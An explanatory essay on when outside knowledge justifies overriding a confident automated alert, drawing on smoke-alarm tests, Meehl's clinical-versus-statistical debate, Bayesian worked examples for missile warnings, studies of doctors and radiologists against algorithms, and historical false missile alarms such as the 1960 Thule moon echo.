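# Overriding confident machine alerts with knowledge from outside the system

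## What outside knowledge is and why a confidence figure leaves it out

Overriding a machine alert means deciding against what an automated system has reported. People do this in kitchens, hospitals, courts and missile-warning centers, often because they know something about the case that nobody gave the machine. How far such knowledge justifies an override depends partly on probability and partly on how people behave when a machine reports high confidence. This question now applies to AI models too, because companies have begun using them to check the output of other machines.

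A smoke alarm goes off in a kitchen while the cook is watching two slices of bread darken in the toaster. The sound is an alert, an automated system's output indicating that something needs action. The smoke particles entering the alarm are its inputs, the data it used to produce that output. The cook is the overseer, the person (or, in other settings, the AI model) who decides whether to act on the alert. Staying put and opening a window is an override, a decision that departs from the system's output. If there is no fire, the alert was a false alarm. If the curtains have caught fire and the cook still does nothing, that is a miss, a real event that nobody acts on. A miss can also happen when the system raises no alert.

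For *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024) made dark toast under a row of twelve alarms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). With the range hood off, older ionization alarms, which sense smoke by its effect on a small electric current, sounded in every test. Older photoelectric alarms, which sense light scattered by smoke, never sounded. New models, built to a standard that includes a test against cooking fumes, sounded half the time. Mensch explains in NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires* that "cooking is almost a fire." The two can produce similar readings at the sensor, but the cook can tell them apart by looking at the toaster.

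The cook has outside knowledge, which is information relevant to the case that is not among the system's inputs. Economists call this private information, and machine-learning researchers call it unobservables. It is also called "out-of-band knowledge," a term adapted from communications security. MITRE ATT&CK's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of cyberattacks and defenses, uses "out-of-band" for a communication path that does not depend on the main network, which may be compromised.

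### What the confidence figure measures

Many systems attach a confidence figure to their alerts, and the figure is easy to misread. A typical classifier turns its inputs into one score for each possible answer, rescales the scores so that they add up to one, and reports the largest as its confidence. The calculation uses only the inputs from the present case and settings that the developers fitted on earlier cases. Two cases with identical inputs therefore get the same figure, even if they differ in other ways.

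A good confidence figure is calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) calls a model calibrated if Pr(Y = y | p̂(x) = p) = p for every value of p. This means that of all the answers the model gives with 90% confidence, nine in ten are right. Calibration is measured across many cases, so a forecaster could achieve it by always announcing the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in such circumstances before anyone considers the alert. Nobody would learn anything about the particular case from that forecast.

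The standard illustration is seventy years old. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the judgment of clinicians with that of statistical tables, and Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells his best-known example. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table has made no mistake. Its figure is an average over both conditions of the leg:

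P(movie | Friday) = P(movie | Friday, leg sound) × P(leg sound | Friday) + P(movie | Friday, leg broken) × P(leg broken | Friday)

Broken legs are rare, so the last term barely changes the average, which stays near 90%. Someone who has seen the plaster cast needs a different probability, P(movie | Friday, leg broken), which is close to zero. Adding more Fridays to the table would not help estimate it, because the table doesn't record whether a leg was broken.

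A fault in the inputs, such as a smeared lens or a failing sensor, may leave traces in the data. The confidence figure can fall in response, but often by too little. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models, half of them built for satellite or aerial images, under simulated cloud and other damage. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy dropped to 0.15, yet the models remained overconfident, and a rule that withheld low-confidence answers would have withheld almost none.

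A model's confidence also depends on which cases its developers had. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) trained classifiers to recognize broad categories from some of their members, then tested them on members left out of training. For example, a model that had learned "animal" from birds and cats might be tested on deer. On the largest benchmark, one standard network was right 91% of the time on familiar kinds, with average confidence of 93%. On unfamiliar kinds it was right 61% of the time, but its average confidence was still 82%. When familiar images were damaged enough to reduce accuracy by the same amount, confidence fell by 17 points on average, compared with 10 for the unfamiliar kinds. A drop in confidence therefore gives some warning of a damaged image, but less warning of a clear image of something new. These results come from benchmark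 photographs, and the gaps may be different sizes for a hospital monitor or a radar. But in each of these systems the confidence figure comes from the same two sources, and a fault that leaves no trace in the data cannot lower it.

### Different information or a better reading

An overseer can also disagree with a machine without knowing anything extra. A radiologist who looks at the scan that triggered an alert and recognizes the suspicious shadow as a rib is reading the same input better. If the system had only the scan, and the radiologist rejects the alert because the patient had surgery at that spot last month, the reason is outside knowledge. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction by separating "access to different information" from differences in internal processing. A better model may one day read the scan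 as well as the radiologist does, but it still could not account for a surgery that the scan does not show unless somebody supplied the record.

General experience is harder to classify as outside knowledge. Rastogi and colleagues count a lifetime of varied experience as a difference in input, but they place the mental models that people build from it under processing. A workable test is whether the overseer could write the reason down as a statement that the system did not have. "The patient had surgery in May" and "this scanner produces streaks when it is cold" both pass. "It just looks wrong to me" does not, although the judgment may be correct.

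*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts an outcome Y from features X, when Y also depends on features Z that the model never receives. Sometimes a person can observe part of Z. For example, a call worker on a child-maltreatment hotline hears the caller, while the model has administrative records. Yet workers in the interview studies the paper reviews were unsure which information the model had. This is a hazard because an overseer who mistakes a fact the model has already used for outside knowledge will count it twice.

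A second sensor, the borderline case, counts as outside knowledge only if it did not feed the alert. Suppose a building's fire panel combines smoke and heat readings into one alert, and a guard sees the high heat reading on another screen and takes it as confirmation. The reading confirms nothing because the alert already includes it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that even a perfectly rational person gains less from combining private information with a machine's signal the more the two overlap.

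Two separately wired alarms can still make the same error. In the toast experiment, both of the older ionization models sounded every time, so a cook who owned one of each would have had two alarms with separate inputs agreeing when there was no fire. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) identifies the correlation between two sources' errors as a key factor in what a decision-maker can gain by combining them. The stricter term "independent channel" therefore means a second source of evidence that shares neither the first system's inputs nor its likely causes of error. A photoelectric alarm comes closer to being one, but its silence doesn't rule out a fire, since NIST notes that this type has traditionally been weaker at sensing flaming fires.

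### Five kinds of outside knowledge

The facts that overseers have used against alerts fall into five kinds, and they differ a good deal in what they can justify.

Background knowledge is knowledge of how the world and its actors usually behave, including base rates. The National Fire Protection Association's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* cites a 2010 poll of people whose smoke alarm had sounded, in which 73% said cooking had set it off and none said a fire had. Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, rejected a satellite warning of five American missiles in 1983. He relied partly on background knowledge, since a real attack seemed unlikely to consist of only five missiles.

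Failure knowledge is knowing how the system goes wrong. For example, a person may know that dark toast sets off ionization smoke alarms, or that a warning system is new and little tested, which was another of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert.

Case facts are details of the current case that the system never received, such as the bread in the toaster, the broken leg or what the caller said on the hotline.

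An independent channel might be a guard's own view of the room, or a ground radar when the alert came from a satellite.

In an active test, the overseer provokes a response from the suspected object. For example, an air-traffic controller might radio an unidentified aircraft and wait for an answer. Getting evidence this way takes time and sometimes carries its own risk.

Background knowledge and failure knowledge share a weakness, which is that neither changes on the day of a real fire. In January 2000 the alarm sounded at about 4:30 in the morning in Boland Hall, a dormitory at Seton Hall University in New Jersey. The building had had 18 false alarms since September, and many of the 640 residents went back to sleep, according to Associated Press' *Three killed, 62 hurt in Seton Hall fire* (2000). The university's later count, in *Remembering the 25th Anniversary of the Boland Hall Fire*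 (2025), is three dead and 58 injured. The residents' background knowledge was accurate, but it gave them no way to distinguish the nineteenth alarm from the others. Many residents soon smelled smoke and heard screams, which were evidence independent of the alarm. One student opened his door "just to check," a crude active test, and saw the ceiling tiles coming down.

Case facts are relevant to the particular alert, but they can explain it without ruling out the danger. For example, burning toast can explain why a smoke alarm is sounding, but the curtains may also be on fire.

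### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, traces the concept to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. It also describes a strict way to measure the bias by counting the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong output. This separates the machine's influence from the mistakes people would have made anyway.

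Automation bias leads people to act on incorrect advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag (errors of omission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both in aviation and monitoring work. Acting on a false alarm is an error of commission, and it can do serious harm even when a human makes the final decision. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that US Army investigators named automation bias as a factor in the loss of two friendly aircraft to Patriot missile crews in 2003. The operators had final authority to fire and trusted an incorrect radar signal. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of a possible tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying"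 on the output.

The opposite fault is unwarranted distrust, which means dismissing output that deserved belief. Horowitz and colleagues call it a trust gap and cite experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey in which people chose human forecasters over an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better. People also lost confidence faster in an algorithm that made mistakes than in a human who did. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that audit software with the help of automated scanners, notes that the older literature on human factors calls over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", and that false alarms often cause disuse. Similarly, Mensch says that people tend to disable smoke alarms after repeated nuisance alarms, which leaves the alarms unable to warn them of a real fire.

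A log can record an override based on a sound outside fact and one based on irritation in the same way, as "alert dismissed." Telling them apart requires knowing what the overseer knew at the time, and judging either as a policy requires knowing what happened in all the other cases.

Stories of rescue leave out the cases where the override was a mistake. An overseer may reason in exactly the same way when dismissing a false alarm, which avoids needless action, and when dismissing a true alert, which produces a miss. A Boland Hall resident who had ignored every alarm since September would have been right eighteen times out of nineteen. Despite that excellent success rate, ignoring the alarms would have been a terrible policy, because the one error did far more harm than eighteen interrupted nights would have. The one disaster doesn't show that overriding is always foolish, either. Judging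 whether to override requires the whole record and an estimate of the harm from each kind of error.

Meehl accepted that a clinician might spot broken legs, meaning decisive facts that the formula lacks, but he insisted on scoring the clinician across all cases. In a review of 136 comparisons that Recht summarizes, clinicians did substantially better than mechanical rules in fewer than 6%. But Meehl's question assumed that both sides had the same data, so on those terms the result compares how well each side used shared data and doesn't test the value of outside knowledge. A 1989 review by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, which *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) quotes, considered clinicians who had interview results that the formula lacked, and reported that they still failed to surpass the formula. This doesn't make broken legs irrelevant,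 but it may mean that people who are allowed to look for them find too many.

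## When an outside fact should outweigh a confident alert

An overseer may notice a fact that is true and relevant but too weak to justify overriding an alert. Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a probability using new evidence, shows how much the fact should change the probability that the alert is correct.

### Bayes' rule and a missile alert

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With H for the event and E for the evidence, the rule reads:

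P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The odds that an event is real after seeing the evidence equal the earlier odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is real than if it is not. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

When attacks are rare, most alerts from even an accurate missile-warning sensor can be false. Suppose, as an illustration not based on any real system, that the chance of an attack in any one watch period is 1 in 10 million in quiet times. The sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 periods without one. An alert therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.00001, or 99,000. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 in 10 million gives odds of 0.0099, a probability of about 1%. Equivalently, a billion quiet watch periods would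 contain about 100 attacks, of which the sensor would catch 99, and about 10,000 false alarms.

Now suppose the duty officer knows that the supposed attacker's leader is on a state visit to the officer's capital. Suppose also that such visits happen on 5% of ordinary days, but would happen on only 0.2% of days when the leader's government attacks. Sensor faults are unrelated to state visits, so the visit is 0.05/0.002, or 25, times as likely if the alert comes from a fault as it is if the attack is real. Dividing the odds of a real attack by 25 leaves a probability of about 0.04%.

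In quiet times the officer had good reason to doubt the alert even without the visit. The visit matters more in a crisis, when the chance of attack might be 1 in 10,000 per watch period. The same alert then puts the odds of an attack at 9.9 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Taking the visit into account lowers that to about 28%, although the sensor performs exactly as before.

The 0.2% is the least reliable number here because, while engineers can count a sensor's false alarms, nobody has a record of attack days from which to count state visits. Petrov's doubt that a real attack would consist of only five missiles depends on a similar guess. An overseer can at least try a less favorable guess and see whether the decision changes. If the visit were only five times as likely with a fault as with an attack, the crisis figure would rise from 28% to 66%.

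Knowledge of how a sensor fails changes the likelihood ratio of the alert itself. Suppose the sensor is new, and the officer thinks there is one chance in ten that its false-alarm rate is really 1 in 1,000. The average rate is then about eleven times the official one, and the crisis probability after an alert falls from 91% to about 48%, even without considering a state visit. A modest doubt has this much effect because the alert's strength as evidence depends almost entirely on false alarms being rare.

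### Repeated alerts and double counting

A second alert from the same sensor feels like confirmation. How much it confirms depends on how likely it was to follow if the first alert was false. For two pieces of evidence, A and then B, the rule becomes:

odds after A and B = odds before × [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A, H) / P(B | A, not H)]

The last ratio is conditional on A. If a fault persists into the next reading with probability 0.9, a second alert has a probability of about 0.99 in a real attack and 0.9 in a false alarm. The ratio is 1.1, so in quiet times the second alert raises the chance of attack from 0.98% to 1.08%. Three more alerts raise it to about 1.4%. An officer who treated the second alert as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 99,000 again and put the chance of attack at 99.9%.

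That officer has counted one piece of evidence twice, and it is easy to make the same mistake with outside facts. The planners may have chosen a prior of 1 in 10 million partly because the two governments were exchanging state visits. If so, the prior already reflects at least part of the visit's effect, and dividing by the full 25 would count that part twice.

An independent channel can give the officer far more information than a repeated alert, even if it is much less accurate. Suppose a ground radar detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 quiet periods. If its errors are independent of the satellite's, a radar alert multiplies the odds of attack by 900, while radar silence divides them by about ten. The table shows the chance of attack in the illustrative example.

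| Evidence | Quiet period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alert | 0.00001% | 0.01% |
| One satellite alert | 1% | 91% |
| Satellite alert, repeated once | 1.1% | 92% |
| Satellite alert and state visit | 0.04% | 28% |
| Satellite alert and silent radar | 0.1% | 50% |
| Satellite alert and radar alert | 90% | 99.99% |

The radar's agreement is much weaker evidence if the two instruments share even a minor cause of error. Suppose one in ten of the satellite's false alarms comes from a condition that also triggers the radar. The radar would then sound in about 10% of the satellite's false alarms instead of 0.1%, and its agreement would multiply the odds of an attack by about 9 instead of 900. In quiet times, the two alerts together would mean an 8% chance of attack, compared with 90% when the radar was independent.

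### The cost of each error

Whether 28% is high enough to act on depends on what the action is. Let F be the extra harm from acting when nothing has happened, M the extra harm from failing to act when the event is real, and p the probability that it is real. Acting carries an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and not acting carries pM. Acting is therefore the better choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

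p / (1 − p) > F / M, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

For a student in a dormitory, leaving for a false alarm (F) means twenty minutes in the cold, while ignoring a real fire (M) may mean death. If M is 10,000 times as bad as F, the student should leave whenever the chance of fire exceeds about 0.01%. Eighteen false alarms in a row are too few to show that the chance is that small.

Launching missiles in response to an alert has a much higher threshold. If a mistaken launch is nine times as bad as a failure to respond, the threshold is 90%. The crisis alert, at 91%, is just above it, and the state visit takes the probability far below it. But the officer can also telephone the radar station, which does almost no harm if the alert is false. If F for the call is 1/10,000 of M, the threshold is again about 0.01%, and even the quiet-period alert with the state visit, at 0.04%, is above it. The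 officer should therefore call the station, even though the visit is an excellent reason not to launch.

The same algebra shows how strong an outside fact must be to reverse a decision. If the odds after the alert are O, a fact that divides them by K reverses the decision only when K is greater than O divided by F/M. In the crisis example, K must exceed 1.1 to stop the launch and 99,000 to make the telephone call pointless. People who disagree about whether a fact was "enough" to justify an override may just be thinking of different actions.

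### Bombers over Kiev and New York

Engineers have tried to make this kind of correction automatic. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (George, Banerjee and Moore, 2018), which the US Missile Defense Agency funded, begins with a sensor that reports Russian bombers at 80% confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York City. The operator could accept both reports, or reject any that look surprising, though that would defeat the purpose of having a sensor. The operator could also correct the figures by hand, for example to 90% for Kiev and 0.01% for New York.

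Those corrected figures introduce the problem and are not results from the model, but Bayes' rule gives the prior probabilities they imply. If the sensor's 80% assumes even prior odds, the reading has a likelihood ratio of 4. Correcting the 80% to 90% over Kiev then requires a prior probability of about 69% that an object there is a Russian bomber, and correcting it to 0.01% over New York requires a prior of about 1 in 40,000. The operator has supplied both priors from general knowledge, and the model is an attempt to derive such numbers from data.

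George and colleagues define context as the pattern of objects appearing together. Their model learns from labeled images how common each type of object is and which types tend to occur together. It treats a new image as a scene drawn from those patterns and each sensor reading as a noisy measurement of an object in the scene, with the noise based on the sensor's stated uncertainty. In one test, the sensor clearly detected a dog beside a blurred object that was equally likely to be another dog, a cat or a pair of skis. The probability of skis was 33% from the sensor alone, 0.65% when the model used patterns from animal pictures, and 64% when it used patterns from sports pictures.

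The estimate for the blurred object moved so far because the sensor reported a large error, 30 percentage points. When a sensor reports high certainty, the model accepts its reading, so it is little help against a confident false alert. An overseer does better to calculate the alert's likelihood ratio from the sensor's record of hits and false alarms, as in the missile example, than from the confidence reported with the alert.

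### When a broken leg counts

Meehl's professor with the broken leg is the extreme case of a fact that should override any actuarial table. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, argue that the example is convincing because both the fact and what follows from it are nearly certain. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone agrees that a person immobilized in a hip cast stays home. A parole board that overrides a formula because a prisoner has "turned a corner" has much less reason to be sure that he has changed or that the change will keep him from reoffending.

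Even a small chance that the outside fact is wrong can greatly weaken it as evidence against the alert. Suppose the missile officer knows of the state visit only from news reports, which miss 2% of real visits and report a visit on 2% of days without one. The leader would actually be visiting on only 0.2% of attack days, so most reports of a visit on those days would be wrong. The likelihood ratio falls from 25 to about 3, which raises the crisis probability from 28% to 76%.

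Meehl supported his warning about broken legs with arithmetic. Grove and Meehl divide a clinician's predictions into those that agree with the formula and those that override it. Where the two agree, they score the same. If the clinician's overrides were right more often than not, the clinician would beat the formula overall. Studies show that clinicians don't, so their overrides must tend to be wrong. Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians miss this because they think of the mistakes an override could have prevented and neglect the ones it would have caused.

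The argument applies to outside knowledge too. Meehl's condition was that both sides have the same data, but in most of the 136 studies behind the argument, the clinicians had everything the formula had and more, and they still rarely did better. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counselors predicted freshmen's grades using interviews, personality and interest tests, and an eight-page form about each student's life. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the high school record did as well as the counselors for women and better for men.

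Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in the argument. Clinicians also depart from a formula when they have no special fact in mind, because they weigh the same facts badly or inconsistently. If a clinician overrides the formula 100 times, 20 of those overrides might rest on genuine broken legs and 80 on inconsistency. If 16 of the 20 are right, they produce a net gain of 12 correct predictions. If only 30 of the 80 are right, they produce a net loss of 20. The clinician ends up 8 behind the formula, but would be 20 behind without the broken-leg overrides. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated these groups, and they suggested that clinicians override only in clear-cut cases.

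The argument also gives every error equal weight. When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, an overseer who acts against reassuring forecasts can be wrong most of the time and still reduce total harm. For the same reason, dismissing alerts can increase total harm even if most of them are false, as at Boland Hall.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) discusses exceptions in which people with extra information predicted better than statistical formulas. In one, an intensive-care specialist who had examined the patients, taken their histories and read their tests predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Examining a patient is a good way to find facts that a score lacks. But once identified, such facts can often be added to a better formula, so the result doesn't show that the specialist was better at combining them. The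 next version, APACHE-III, outperformed such judgments in predicting who would survive to leave the hospital.

Showing people the formula's answer and letting them improve on it did not solve the problem in the few settings Dawes and colleagues could find. In an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants picked past winners of a baseball award after learning a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have scored higher if they had always followed it.

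Recht argues that scoring clinicians across all their cases, as Meehl proposed in 1954, largely settles their comparison with statistical rules in advance. Any rule must give the same prediction to everyone whose recorded data are identical, and the best prediction for such a group follows from its past rate of outcomes. When predictions are judged on average, a person can do better than the one based on that rate only by telling apart people whose recorded data are the same.

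### A test for knowledge the inputs lack

Researchers can use past records to check whether experts add information beyond an algorithm's inputs. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. It uses the algorithm's inputs X, the expert's decision Ŷ and the eventual outcome Y for each past case. If the expert adds nothing beyond the inputs, then among cases with the same X, knowing the decision should not help predict the outcome. Statisticians write this as Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, meaning that Y and Ŷ are independent given X.

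The researcher first pairs cases with identical inputs, or nearly identical ones where exact matches run out, and adds up the expert's errors across all the pairs. A computer then flips a coin for each pair and, on heads, swaps the expert's two decisions. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times and adds up the errors in each shuffled record. If the expert was only reacting to the inputs, the real record should have about as many errors as a typical shuffled one. If almost every shuffled record has more errors than the real one, the expert was using information outside the inputs to tell the cases apart.

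Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that helps with this decision, uses nine facts about the patient. It leaves out, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse and which a doctor can ask about. The outcome to predict was an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to the hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

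Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair changed the number of errors in only 44. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who later had a bad outcome and sent the other home, and in 2 they had done the reverse. The real decisions produced fewer errors than the shuffled ones so consistently that the probability of this happening by luck was below one in a thousand. This is strong evidence that the doctors knew something that was not in the nine inputs and that no algorithm restricted to those inputs could recover. It is weaker evidence of how much they knew, because in the other 956 pairs the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome.

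Admission can itself affect the outcome. An admitted patient has more opportunity to receive an urgent procedure, which would make the decision to admit look wise. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not account for this. This is worse for bail judges, who never see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The problem is probably smaller in these hospitals, because a separate specialist usually decided on procedures and the data included readmissions.

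### Less accurate and still informative

The same doctors made the right decision for 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone scoring above 7 was right for 79%. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might conclude that the doctors had nothing to contribute.

Part of the difference comes from how much harm a missed case does. The doctors admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need it, while the score with its cutoff at 7 caught only 73%. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctors would miss about 4 serious cases and admit about 440 people needlessly, while the score would miss about 113 and needlessly admit about 93. On those figures, the doctors' decisions do less harm if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a needless admission. But with a more cautious cutoff of 1, the score caught 98% of serious cases and was right for 60% of patients, still more often than the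 doctors.

The other reason is that an expert may know more than the algorithm but use that knowledge clumsily. Alur and colleagues give a small model in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded part X, an unrecorded part U and some noise. The algorithm uses X precisely but has no access to U. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some random error. If X varies a lot and U only a little, the algorithm's forecasts will be much more accurate than the expert's. Yet the expert's forecasts contain information about U that the algorithm can't get elsewhere, so combining the two forecasts could give a better one than either alone.

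*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) reanalyzes an experiment that shows the same pattern outside medicine. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67% of the time, while a model using 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72% of the time. But among photographs that the model scored about the same, the human guesses still helped predict which groups had escaped.

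### Cases that look the same to the algorithm

A hospital can know that doctors add something on average without knowing which patients should see a doctor before the score decides. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups whose members had identical inputs. Most groups had only a handful of patients, too few to show whether the doctors' judgment was useful for that kind of patient.

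The solution is to form larger groups of cases that need not be identical but that no available algorithm can usefully tell apart. A group S is α-indistinguishable, for a class of models F, if for every model f in the class

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. When α is close to zero, none of the models' predictions are closely related to who in the group turns out to be positive. Grouping these cases together has already captured what the models can learn about them. Using simple decision trees as the models, Alur and colleagues reduced more than 5,000 possible combinations of patient characteristics to seven such groups.

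Inside each group, the method fits a simple regression that predicts the outcome Y from the expert's judgment Ŷ alone. Alur and colleagues prove that for every model f in the class,

E[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

where E is the average within the group, and γ and β are the numbers that make the regression fit best. The left side contains the squared error from using the expert, and the right side contains the squared error of the model. The expert's advantage therefore grows with the covariance between judgment and outcome. If the covariance is zero, β is zero as well, and the method ignores the expert for that group. It gives a hospital a way to decide from past results where human judgment deserves a hearing, so that nobody has to rely on how sure the doctor feels.

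The researchers tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists did about as well as eight leading algorithms. But the radiologists did better on the 148 cases, nearly 30%, in which all eight algorithms flagged a collapse. They correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in that group who had no collapse, while the algorithms cleared none. The correct answers came from a majority vote of other radiologists, which may have favored the human readers somewhat.

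The radiologists in this test saw only the X-ray, the same input as the algorithms, so they contributed a better reading of it rather than outside knowledge. Cases can be indistinguishable to a class of models either because the inputs lack the information that separates them or because the models can't extract it. The difference is certain to come from outside the inputs only when the inputs match exactly, as with the paired bleeding patients.

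The X-ray figures also show that one dissenting opinion may be weak evidence against an alert. The radiologist who cleared 43% of the healthy patients in the group also cleared 16% of those with a collapsed lung. That radiologist was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to say "no" when the lung was not collapsed, and the ratios for the other two radiologists were about 1.7 and 2.9. If three-quarters of the patients flagged by all eight algorithms really had a collapsed lung, a "no" from the first radiologist would reduce the chance to about 53%. That would be a good reason to order another scan, but not to send the patient home.

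## Case reports: false missile warnings that officers rejected

The duty officer who doubts a missile alert because of a state visit resembles the commander in a well-known story from October 1960, who rejected a warning of nuclear attack after learning that the Soviet leader was in New York. Officers rejected other false warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Official records and later interviews show that these alerts were often closed by something other than what the officers knew from outside the system.

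### The moon over Thule

The United States opened the first site of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a radar near Thule, Greenland, at the start of October 1960. *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history by Ray, describes four antennas, each bigger than a football field, that together sent out two flat fans of radar pulses, one above the other. A Soviet missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. Computers would calculate its path and predict where it would land, giving NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attack, at least 15 minutes' notice.

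On 5 October, days after the site opened, the moon rose into the radar's lower fan and set off a level-five alarm, the highest at the time. A radar judges distance by how long an echo takes to return. The moon's echoes took 2.6 seconds, so long that the equipment could mistake them for quick echoes of later pulses. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the system's stated certainty of an attack as 99.9%.

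Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* gives the best-known version of what happened next. Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander, asked his intelligence chief, Harris Hull, where Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York at the United Nations. Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would not fire a massive strike at their own leader and called off the alert.

Khrushchev was in New York, but it is less certain that this was why the officers disbelieved the alarm. Ray writes that they disbelieved it because no predictions of impact followed. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a 1975 study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same reason and adds that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, also treated the alarm as false. Neither account of the incident mentions Khrushchev.

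The early press coverage doesn't support the story either. In December, a few weeks after the first reports in London, the National Guardian (1960), a New York weekly, described the scare without mentioning Khrushchev. When CBS re-created the night for television during the Kennedy presidency, Time magazine's review attributed the commander's decision to the lack of any point of origin or impact on the computers. The question about Khrushchev may come from John Hubbell's 1961 article in Reader's Digest. If so, it was first published some months after the event.

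Accounts conflict on many other details. Time's review reports more than a hundred objects crossing the screens, while *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper report from about a year after the event, describes a single missile. A different Time article, *Reaching for the Moon*, credits Brainerd Holmes, an engineer on the project, with recognizing the moon from a description over the telephone. In the National Guardian's version, the officers at Thule caught the mistake themselves but needed half an hour to find a radio because an iceberg had cut their cable. Ray also records broken cables in this period, but he blames fishing trawlers, and he dates the second main communications route to September 1961. Wright found that some accounts describe a calm check of the equipment and others something close to panic.

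Suppose Slemon did ask the question. Khrushchev's visit was a case fact that gave good reason to doubt that Moscow had ordered an attack that day. It was much weaker evidence against an accidental launch or one by a rebellious commander. The missing impact predictions were evidence against any launch, whatever its cause, since the computers should have predicted an impact for anything headed for North America. These missing predictions were a gap in the system's own output rather than outside knowledge, but the officers could recognize the gap because they knew what a real attack should look like on their displays.

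The officers could not check the warning against a second site, because the matching radar in Alaska began operating in 1961 and the one in England in 1963. Waiting 20 minutes would have shown that the signals came from the moon, but the officers could not count on having that long. The moon took 20 minutes to climb from the lower radar fan to the upper, far too slow for a missile whose whole flight lasts 33 to 46 minutes.

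Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. Vehicles driving near the antennas caused electrical interference, which officers discounted because it appeared in only one fan. Then satellites and their fragments began setting off alarms in both fans, so officers could not rule out these alarms by waiting for the second fan. Another modification in July 1961 stopped them.

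### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

By 1979 NORAD had satellites that detected the heat of a missile's engine, as well as ground radars that tracked the missile. Its computers in Colorado analyzed the data and sent the results to command posts at the Pentagon, at SAC in Nebraska and at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

On 9 November 1979, missile-warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulated missiles appeared on the live displays. Reporters heard that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) give a more complicated explanation, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

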